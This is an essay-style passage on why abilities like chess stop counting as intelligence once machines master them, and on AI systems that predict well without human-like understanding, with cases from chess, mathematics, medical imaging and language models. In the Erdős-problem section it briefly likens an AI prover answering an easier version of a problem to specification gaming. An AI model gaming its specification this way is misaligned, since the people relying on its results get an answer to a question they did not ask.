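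*A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2004) attributed the progress of chess programs mainly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation, and hardly at all to anything one might call artificial intelligence. The paper presented a rival program that improved by learning, and the arithmetic suggests that it understated the role of search methods, because speed alone would have added much less depth. Newell and Simon, who hoped for humanlike chess programs, were among several researchers who independently invented alpha-beta pruning, which helped make search-based programs work.

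In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a sacrifice so odd that Kasparov suspected a human had intervened. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained long afterwards that the program had failed to settle on a best move and a safeguard had made it play one at random. A human opponent usually has a reason for a strange move. Kasparov looked for one, and Distillations suggests that his worry over the move contributed to his blunder in the last game.

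### What people said afterwards

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before the 1997 match. After Deep Blue won a single game from Kasparov in February 1996, he told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared this to flying without flapping wings, and did not conclude that Kasparov was a shallow thinker. Years later he still regarded Deep Blue as a diversion because its good play explained nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard, an argument quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

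The computer scientist Ernest Davis assessed the failed forecast in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov had won the 1996 match and before he lost the next one. Davis wrote that Deep Blue knew "astonishingly little about chess." It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. It could not explain what checkmate is, or answer whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one, which any beginner can work out from the fact that bishops move diagonally.

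Davis thought Hofstadter was wrong about chess but right about intelligence. His example was Kasparov, who had beaten Deep Blue by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them. Deep Blue could not do the same. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later, but Davis had already allowed that a faster machine might overcome this advantage within a match. He claimed only that a reasoner who can abstract will adapt far better elsewhere.

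The result lowered the standing of chess among the wider public, although neither its rules nor the way grandmasters thought about it had changed. In *Hostages*, Mordecki (2026) recalls that chess lost its aura as one of humanity's most important intellectual activities and became "nothing more than a game," though an interesting and deep one.

### A known mechanism stops looking like thought

One explanation is that a procedure looks like thinking only until people understand how it works. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program in 1961 that beat people at five-in-a-row, and concluded that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool observers for a while. He measured success by how many people the program fooled and how long they took to catch on. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people dismiss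 it as just a computation.

This explanation fits Deep Blue well. Anyone who has followed the arithmetic above can see that the program gets its results by checking a great many positions, so it no longer seems mysterious. The explanation fits other cases badly, such as ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum published in 1966 that turned a user's statements into questions like a therapist's. Its method was very simple, but some people who knew how it worked still attributed understanding to it.

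Large language models are a counterexample in the other direction. Nobody wrote their procedures, and researchers have worked out only parts of them, so on this explanation they should still seem mysterious. But they don't seem so to everyone. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) reports that Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford, noticed people responding to each new advance by saying it was "just mimicry and pattern matching". Perhaps people think they know the mechanism because they know the models are trained to predict the next word. That would confuse the task with the procedure, since a system could predict the next word of a sum by remembering similar sums or by adding.

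### The task was a sign of something else

Chess may have mattered because of what comes with it in people. Every human grandmaster can also learn a new card game, explain checkmate to a child and hold a conversation. Write *W* for this wider ability and *C* for playing excellent chess. How strongly *C* indicates *W* depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(C \mid W)}{P(C \mid \text{not } W)}.$$

Few people with wide ability play excellent chess, but almost no one without it does, because someone who cannot follow an explanation will not become a grandmaster. Excellent chess is therefore strong evidence that a person has wide ability. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play excellent chess without wide ability. Since the chance of this is not negligible for machines, good chess by itself is poor evidence that a machine can do anything else.

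This is the best supported of the usual explanations, because Davis could name simple things that Deep Blue could not do. It also explains why a narrow procedure was enough. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, pointed out that chess programs rely on each position having a limited number of moves. The same approach did poorly at Go, which has far more moves per position, and machines reached the top level in Go only with learned systems.

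People seem to have picked chess as a test partly because few of them are good at it, but difficulty for people is a bad guide to difficulty for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that seeing and walking rely on hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary refinement that people are unaware of, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

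As of 2026, about half of the paradox still holds. Learned systems recognise objects and transcribe speech well, though not always in the way people do. Perception was hard for programs that people wrote by hand, and training on large amounts of data removed much of that difficulty. Physical skill has improved more slowly, and robots are still far worse than an ordinary adult at handling unfamiliar objects in a cluttered room.

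### Success turns into engineering

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the successes of AI and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI. Once programs could do these tasks reliably, people came to regard them as ordinary software. When the phrase "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation with funders, researchers also had a reason to call their work something else.

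That is a good account of what happened to the label "AI", but it predicts a slow change as a technology spreads. Hofstadter revised his view of chess within days of one game, and Deep Blue was an exhibition machine that never spread. Companies once avoided the name "AI" and now eagerly attach it to their products, but people still deny that the products think.

A well-known saying blurs the two matters. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet," but he writes in his *CV* that what he said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The popular version, like McCorduck's paradox, is about which research counts as AI. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by an intelligence they suppose to be unique, and who therefore have to find another name for whatever a machine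 or an animal can do.

### People protect a sense of being special

The psychologists Santoro and Monin have tested something close to Tesler's idea. They listed 20 human attributes and expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten as distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. The 200 people they surveyed broadly agreed. They rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, even on doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

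The researchers then had about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than people who had read about trees. Further experiments, which brought the total to 5,111 participants, addressed the possibility that people were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In one, a brief mention of progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

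Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, but their finding is narrower than the older use of the phrase. They had predicted that people would also rate the shared attributes as less essential to being human, but ratings of those attributes, such as logic, did not fall among readers of the AI article. They should have fallen if people protected their self-image by deciding that whatever machines can do never mattered. The studies also asked about human nature in general, not what any particular task requires, and took place in the months before ChatGPT became widely known.

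Experiments on art provide closer evidence of redefinition. In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* found that people liked the same artwork less, judged it less creative and felt less awe when its label said that an AI had made it. The artwork itself can't explain these lower ratings. People can reasonably care how a painting was made, but that doesn't by itself make the picture less creative. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, which suggests that the lower ratings came partly from a wish to protect that belief.

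People sometimes blur, rather than sharpen, the line between humans and machines when machines become more like them. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that customers who saw a humanlike mind in machines with social and emotional skills then judged human employees as less human and closer to the machines, and treated them worse. The effect reversed when the machines had abilities that no human has. The wish to feel special can be measured, but the direction of its effect depends on the machine, and it cannot explain why Davis's questions about bishops were good.

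### Correcting an error or moving the bar

*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, begins with a dinner guest who was impressed by language models but asserted that they are clearly not intelligent. It argues that usage defines "intelligent", as it does "water", a word that is surprisingly vague about how many minerals the liquid may contain. That settles what the word means but not what someone should expect a system to do next, and a redefinition can be right or wrong about those expectations.

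Redefining a task corrects an error when the new definition replaces a false belief about how the task must be done and makes predictions that could fail. The belief that excellent chess requires general intelligence was false. Its replacement, that a machine can play excellent chess by search and have no other ability, correctly predicted that Deep Blue would be useless at explaining checkmate. Anyone who still held the old belief in 1997 would have expected Deep Blue to have abilities it lacked.

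A requirement added after a machine performs a task is unjustified if it rules nothing out or if people are exempt from it. The chess masters de Groot studied owed much of their strength to recognising familiar patterns, so dismissing a system's chess as "only pattern matching" would disqualify them too. To be useful, the objection would have to identify a kind of position where the system's pattern recognition fails and a person's does not. Such positions may exist, and finding one would reveal a real difference between the system and human players.

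By this standard, the same sentence can either correct an error or move the bar. "It doesn't really understand" corrects an error if the speaker predicts which questions the system will get wrong. If the system then gets them right, the speaker has to revise their opinion. People who choose a new question each time and never revise their opinion are moving the bar, even if each question is fair.

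### Proofs that machines find

Mathematics is a harder case than chess because a proof, unlike a chess move, contains reasons. By 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that proved theorems in logic, but the theorems were already well known. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and human markers read them. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, reported that the markers found Google DeepMind's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

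Olympiad problems have known answers, but in January 2026 AI systems provided an early example of solving a problem without one, Problem 728 on the list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to determine how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* while *a*!*b*! still divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Kevin Barreto gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. After some feedback on a first attempt, the two systems produced a proof that Lean accepted.

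Nat Sothanaphan then translated it into ordinary mathematical prose. The proof turns the question into one about the binomial coefficients $\binom{2m}{m}$, the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, and uses a nineteenth-century theorem of Ernst Kummer. By this theorem, the number of times a prime *p* divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, when *m* = 3, the coefficient is 20, or 2 × 2 × 5. Adding 3 to itself produces two carries in base 2 (11 + 11 = 110), one in base 5 (3 + 3 = 11) and none in base 3 (10 + 10 = 20), which matches the factorization. The rest of the proof uses a counting argument to show that some *m* produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

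A human specialist might well have written this proof. Sothanaphan noted that its strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance. The mathematician Terence Tao credited AI with solving the problem more or less autonomously, but added that people had already proved similar results by similar methods. The systems came to write the proof in a different way than a person would, however. Mordecki estimates that a person meets between a hundred million and a billion words by adulthood, while the largest models train on about ten trillion words or pieces of words. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line without knowing how the model searched for it.

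Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement it proves is the one mathematicians cared about. In November 2025 Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 as a website had listed it, which turned out to be easier than the version in an earlier paper. The proof was correct but answered slightly the wrong question, much as in the cases of specification gaming in the previous section. People still had to compare the statement with what Erdős had meant.

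### Proving or understanding

Problem 728 was a minor one, but AI systems proved much more famous conjectures later in 2026. Mordecki, a mathematician in Uruguay, compares his profession's position to that of chess after Deep Blue and expects problem-solving to change drastically. AI does not yet seem able to produce new theories or essentially new problems, he writes, but that is "probably a matter of time." Some journals have temporarily stopped taking submissions because they were receiving too many manuscripts.

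He thinks the remaining job of mathematicians is to know, preserve, reorganise, enlarge and transmit a body of knowledge. He argues that people have to do research to understand mathematics well enough to pass it on. On this account, the task is understanding, and proofs are one of its products. A sceptic could say that he is redefining the task because his own job is at risk.

The timing counts against the sceptic, because Mordecki takes the idea from a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, by the leading geometer William Thurston. Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, not only how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a very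 long computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought they had few real doubts about the result but wanted to understand why it was true, and the calculation did not help them do that.

Thurston applied the same standard to himself. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject. He believed that his papers had given them results without the way of thinking behind them, and in his next field he spent much more time explaining. His proofs were correct but failed this standard years before any language model existed, so the standard was not invented to exclude machines.

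Thurston's point does not exclude machines, either. Tao found the ease with which AI tools could write and rewrite explanations of the proof of problem 728 more interesting than the solution itself. If models explain proofs better than most mathematicians do, then anyone who redefined the task as explanation because they thought machines could never explain will have been wrong. Thurston's point will still hold, because it concerns the purpose of mathematics. A theorem that nobody understands does not advance human understanding, whether a person or a machine proved it, but a machine does advance it by teaching people why the theorem is true.

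We don't yet know whether people can keep that understanding while machines do most of the proving. Mordecki asks whether an engineer who has an AI system but never learned to differentiate a function or calculate a volume could still detect a wrong result, though nobody has yet trained a generation of engineers that way.

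## Prediction without the human explanation: patient records, scans and text

Thurston wanted a proof to explain why a theorem is true. Statisticians have had a similar argument about forecasts, because a formula can predict an outcome well while revealing little about its causes. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Both picture nature as a box that takes in some facts *x*, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and produces an outcome *y*. Data modellers assume a formula for the inside of the box, often a straight line plus random noise, then estimate its coefficients and interpret them as facts about the world. Algorithmic modellers assume nothing about the inside and look for any function that accurately predicts *y* on cases not used to fit it. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

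Breiman had come to the minority view as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which chemical compounds contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study each one. He built a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and it was correct about 95% of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

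Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from an assumed formula are about the formula, and that many formulas fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations have almost the same error but imply that different variables matter. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in much larger image networks two decades later.

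Breiman's favourite method, the random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees. On one letter-recognition test, its error rate was 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. But nobody can follow how a hundred trees together reach a prediction, and Breiman graded the forest A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

The statistician David Cox replied that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. He asked what would happen to American cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. The records come from a country where no such cut took place, so a function that fits them perfectly may still give the wrong answer. Held-out data are a good test only as long as new cases arise in the same way as the old ones, and acting on a prediction can change how they arise.

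### Chomsky and Norvig on language

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related complaint at a symposium in 2011. He said that statistical work on language had adopted a notion of success new to science, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* and traced the quarrel to Breiman's two cultures. He took Chomsky to be objecting mainly to algorithmic models, which describe what people say but not why they say it.

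One of Chomsky's arguments dates from 1957, when statistical models typically predicted a word from the few words before it. English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle with electrical equipment" but "she never, ever, ever fiddles" with it. If a model uses only the previous *n* words, a speaker can put more than *n* copies of "ever" between the subject and the verb, and the model can no longer match them. Norvig accepted this but pointed out that it applies only to models with a short, fixed memory.

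Chomsky had also observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had encountered neither sentence. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it rated the grammatical order about 10,000 times more probable than the reverse. Such a model can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from text that doesn't contain the example.

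Chomsky's remaining objection is about procedure. According to Norvig's summary, Chomsky held that such models simulate language "completely the wrong way", because a speaker starts from a meaning and builds a sentence to express it. Norvig answered that listeners face a different problem from speakers. A listener has to work out from a noisy signal what the speaker most likely meant, which requires some idea of what people are likely to say.

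One example in Norvig's essay supports Chomsky more than Norvig seems to have intended. If each of *n* Supreme Court justices shakes hands with every other, the number of handshakes is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices is just as accurate, since the court has nine. Norvig calls these the same theory, but concedes that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice. The formula gives 45 handshakes for ten justices, a case the table doesn't cover.

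### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and reanalyses one of the project's datasets. The dataset contains 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died.

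The project compared methods by area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the facts, reached 0.77.

The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they had a history of asthma. This pattern in the records was real, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in serious danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

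Some invented numbers show how an accurate prediction could then kill people. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of all patients die under usual care. For each asthmatic, a model trained on hospital records should predict

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 0.05,$$

and new records from the same hospitals will confirm it. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know

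$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}) = 0.25.$$

If a hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, 250 of 1,000 asthmatics would die instead of 50. Because the prediction fails only when someone acts on it, the error wouldn't show up in more records or in tests at another hospital that treated asthmatics the same way.

The team could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma information, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women might also have received especially good care, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change its sign.

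Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural networks. The 2015 paper says the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana's later slides say "probably". The guess is reasonable, since the networks learned from the same records and predicted outcomes more accurately.

For their own analysis, Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

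Here *p* is the probability of death. Each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each *f<sub>ij</sub>* covers a pair of facts. A doctor can inspect every curve and redraw any that is dangerous. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so Breiman's trade-off between accuracy and readability did not appear on these records.

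The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Patients without a recorded result for a certain blood test had a lower risk too, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy, so the model was partly relying on the doctors' judgement.

Even with readable curves, the repair depends on a doctor who already knows that asthma is dangerous. The records can't show how asthmatics would have done at home, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. A doctor could also delete a surprising pattern that was true. Whether to repair the model depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to forecast what happens under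 usual care.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether chest X-rays, which show lungs and not doctors' decisions, are a safer basis for prediction than patient records. It used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for a scan, and images there were also labelled as pneumonia more readily.

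A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It did better on the NIH and Mount Sinai mixture than on either part alone, with an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

The hospital itself explains most of this. Of all the pneumonia images in the two collections, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, and of all the images without pneumonia, 79.9% came from the NIH. Imagine a detector that gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

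$$\frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} = 0.857,$$

although it never looks at a lung. Zech and colleagues tried such a detector on their test images and got 0.861.

A network could easily have used this cue. When the researchers trained one to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians mark left or right with a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify it without the token. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated emergency patients from ward patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

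To check that networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia when this improves their predictions, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
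|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored in ordinary testing and the lower it tended to score on the Indiana images. The balanced set gave the lowest score in ordinary testing and the highest in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but the improvement in ordinary testing is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

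During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many detectors on even worse data. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources also separated positive images from negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negatives from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

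DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. The networks also seemed to use the lungs to some extent. When the researchers trained a second system to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as well as changing the markers and borders.

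Developers should always test a detector in a new hospital, but some misleading cues work in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network can find the tube much more easily than the collapse. It might therefore pass tests everywhere and still miss untreated patients in an emergency room, who are the ones doctors need it to find.

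These detectors probably did little direct harm. Alex DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. The lasting problem was that much of the research was unusable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of usable models a year into the pandemic, and offers software that inspects images before anyone trains a model on them.

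Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each look for one suspected cue. These networks could tell positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can find only cues that someone already suspects.

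### Signals that doctors do not use

An unfamiliar cue can still be valid. A hospital's metal token correlates with pneumonia only because of where the images came from, but other cues reflect something real in the body that people have never learned to see. A network that uses one of these isn't taking a shortcut, because the cue works on new patients too.

The best-known example is predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that could do this with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

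Replications soon followed, with lower scores. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network was right 86.5% of the time on similar photographs and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) got an AUC of 0.80 from 135,667 images of a mixed group of patients. The lower scores suggest that the first network's success depended partly on its particular data, but they are still far better than guessing.

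Better evidence that the signal is real comes from work that did not use a neural network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* measured features that eye doctors already knew, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A simple weighted formula based on these features distinguished young men from young women with an AUC of 0.779. On average, the women had more oval discs and one artery that ran closer to the centre of vision. Neural networks often score higher, so they may rely on other features as well.

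Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. Body mass index, an obvious possible explanation, predicted race barely better than chance. The result is hard to interpret because racial categories are imprecise and social, and they correlate with differences in where people live, how ill they are when they reach a hospital and which machines scan them.

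An ultrasound study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), separates the two possibilities better. It tested networks trained on videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex remained accurate at a second institution, as expected, since hearts differ visibly with both. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting race indirectly, through other characteristics that differed between the groups. This finding may not apply to X-rays, which record different things.

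Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone (measurements such as pulse and blood pressure). Deleting race from hospital records may therefore not prevent a model from using it. If one group has received worse care, a model could learn to predict that care, as the pneumonia models learned to predict the good care that asthmatics got.

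### Predicting the next word

Language models learn from text in a similar way, by predicting what came next under ordinary conditions. Software first divides the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the logarithmic one from the opening section, added up over the whole text:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

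where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the token that actually came at position *t*. To predict well across many kinds of text, a model has to pick up spelling, grammar, facts and a certain amount of reasoning. Predicting the last line of a detective story may require working out who did it.

It also has to learn how common things are. Suppose writers continue a certain phrase with one word 90% of the time and another word 10% of the time. A model that gives the first word probability *p* has an average loss of

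$$-0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.9. The calculation is the same if the rarer word is the correct one and the common word is a popular mistake.

This is useful when the input is ambiguous, as it was for Norvig's listener. It can do harm when the input determines the answer but the model's working is slightly uncertain. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and its partial working favours a rare word over a common one by 4 to 1. If the common word is 100 times as likely in that sentence, the combined odds favour the common word by 25 to 1. The model will then write a sentence that sounds natural but decodes the message incorrectly.

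### The cipher experiment

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted errors of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it. They argued that to understand a language model, we should ask what problem it was trained to solve, much as Marr began with the task. They expected models to do better when the answer, the question or the task was common in text, even if the task had only one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including the letter counting described in the opening section.

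Their main example was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". A person can decode such a message by moving every letter back 13 places, whether or not the result is a sensible sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which internet users have long used to hide jokes and spoilers, than with less common shifts.

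People can make the same mistake. Proofreaders miss errors because they see the word they expect, and a tired person decoding a message might guess the ending. But people can easily stop guessing and work letter by letter, and OpenAI's models improved greatly when they did something similar. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 write out its working before answering, but its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was. It also made more mistakes when each letter had to be shifted further, which would not happen if it only recalled familiar phrases. GPT-4 seems to have combined real decoding with guesses about the likely message.

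In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But on shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. It also wrote less reasoning when the answer was likely.

Newer models are much stronger, and on tasks where they make almost no mistakes, accuracy will no longer reveal the tendency, though the amount of reasoning they need might. Training that rewards correct answers reduces the advantage of plausible wrong ones, but it starts from a network already trained to predict the next token.

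### Routes through Manhattan

A model can also predict accurately without the understanding a person would expect it to have. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. A trained network nearly always produced a legal route between a new pair of places, and a passenger would have assumed that it had learned the layout of the streets.

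The researchers tested this with two rules that any true map follows. If two journeys end at the same junction with the same destination, the same onward routes must be possible. If they end at different junctions, at least one onward route should be possible from one junction but not the other. The networks often broke both rules. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

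The flaws mattered when a journey did not go as planned. When the researchers forced detours on about 1% of turns, the share of journeys that one network completed legally fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Such detours would hardly trouble a taxi driver who knows the city. The network had learned routes that taxis usually take, and a detour put it somewhere that its training journeys rarely went.

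### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planets orbiting stars, and it learned to predict the planets' later positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force between two masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> at a distance *r*:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

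If the network had found this law, teaching it to output the force should have been easy. The researchers trained it further on examples of forces and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula they got was complicated and made no physical sense, and they got a different one when they used a different sample of solar systems.

A simple case shows how the positions can be right without the force. When a planet moves in a circle around its star at a steady speed, its positions *p* at equal intervals satisfy

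$$p_{t+1} = 2\cos(\theta)\,p_t - p_{t-1},$$

where *θ* is the angle it covers in each interval, and one can work out *θ* from three earlier positions. The formula predicts the planet's position forever, but it contains no mass and no force, and it can't say what would happen if the star became twice as heavy. Real orbits are ellipses and need something more elaborate. The network presumably learned a more flexible method of continuing a curve, which was all that its training rewarded.

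### A board inside the network

A study of the board game Othello had a different result. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, giving it no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

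The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and the best ones were wrong about 1.7% of the time. They then changed the activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach. The network was therefore using an internal record of the board and hadn't just memorised sequences of moves.

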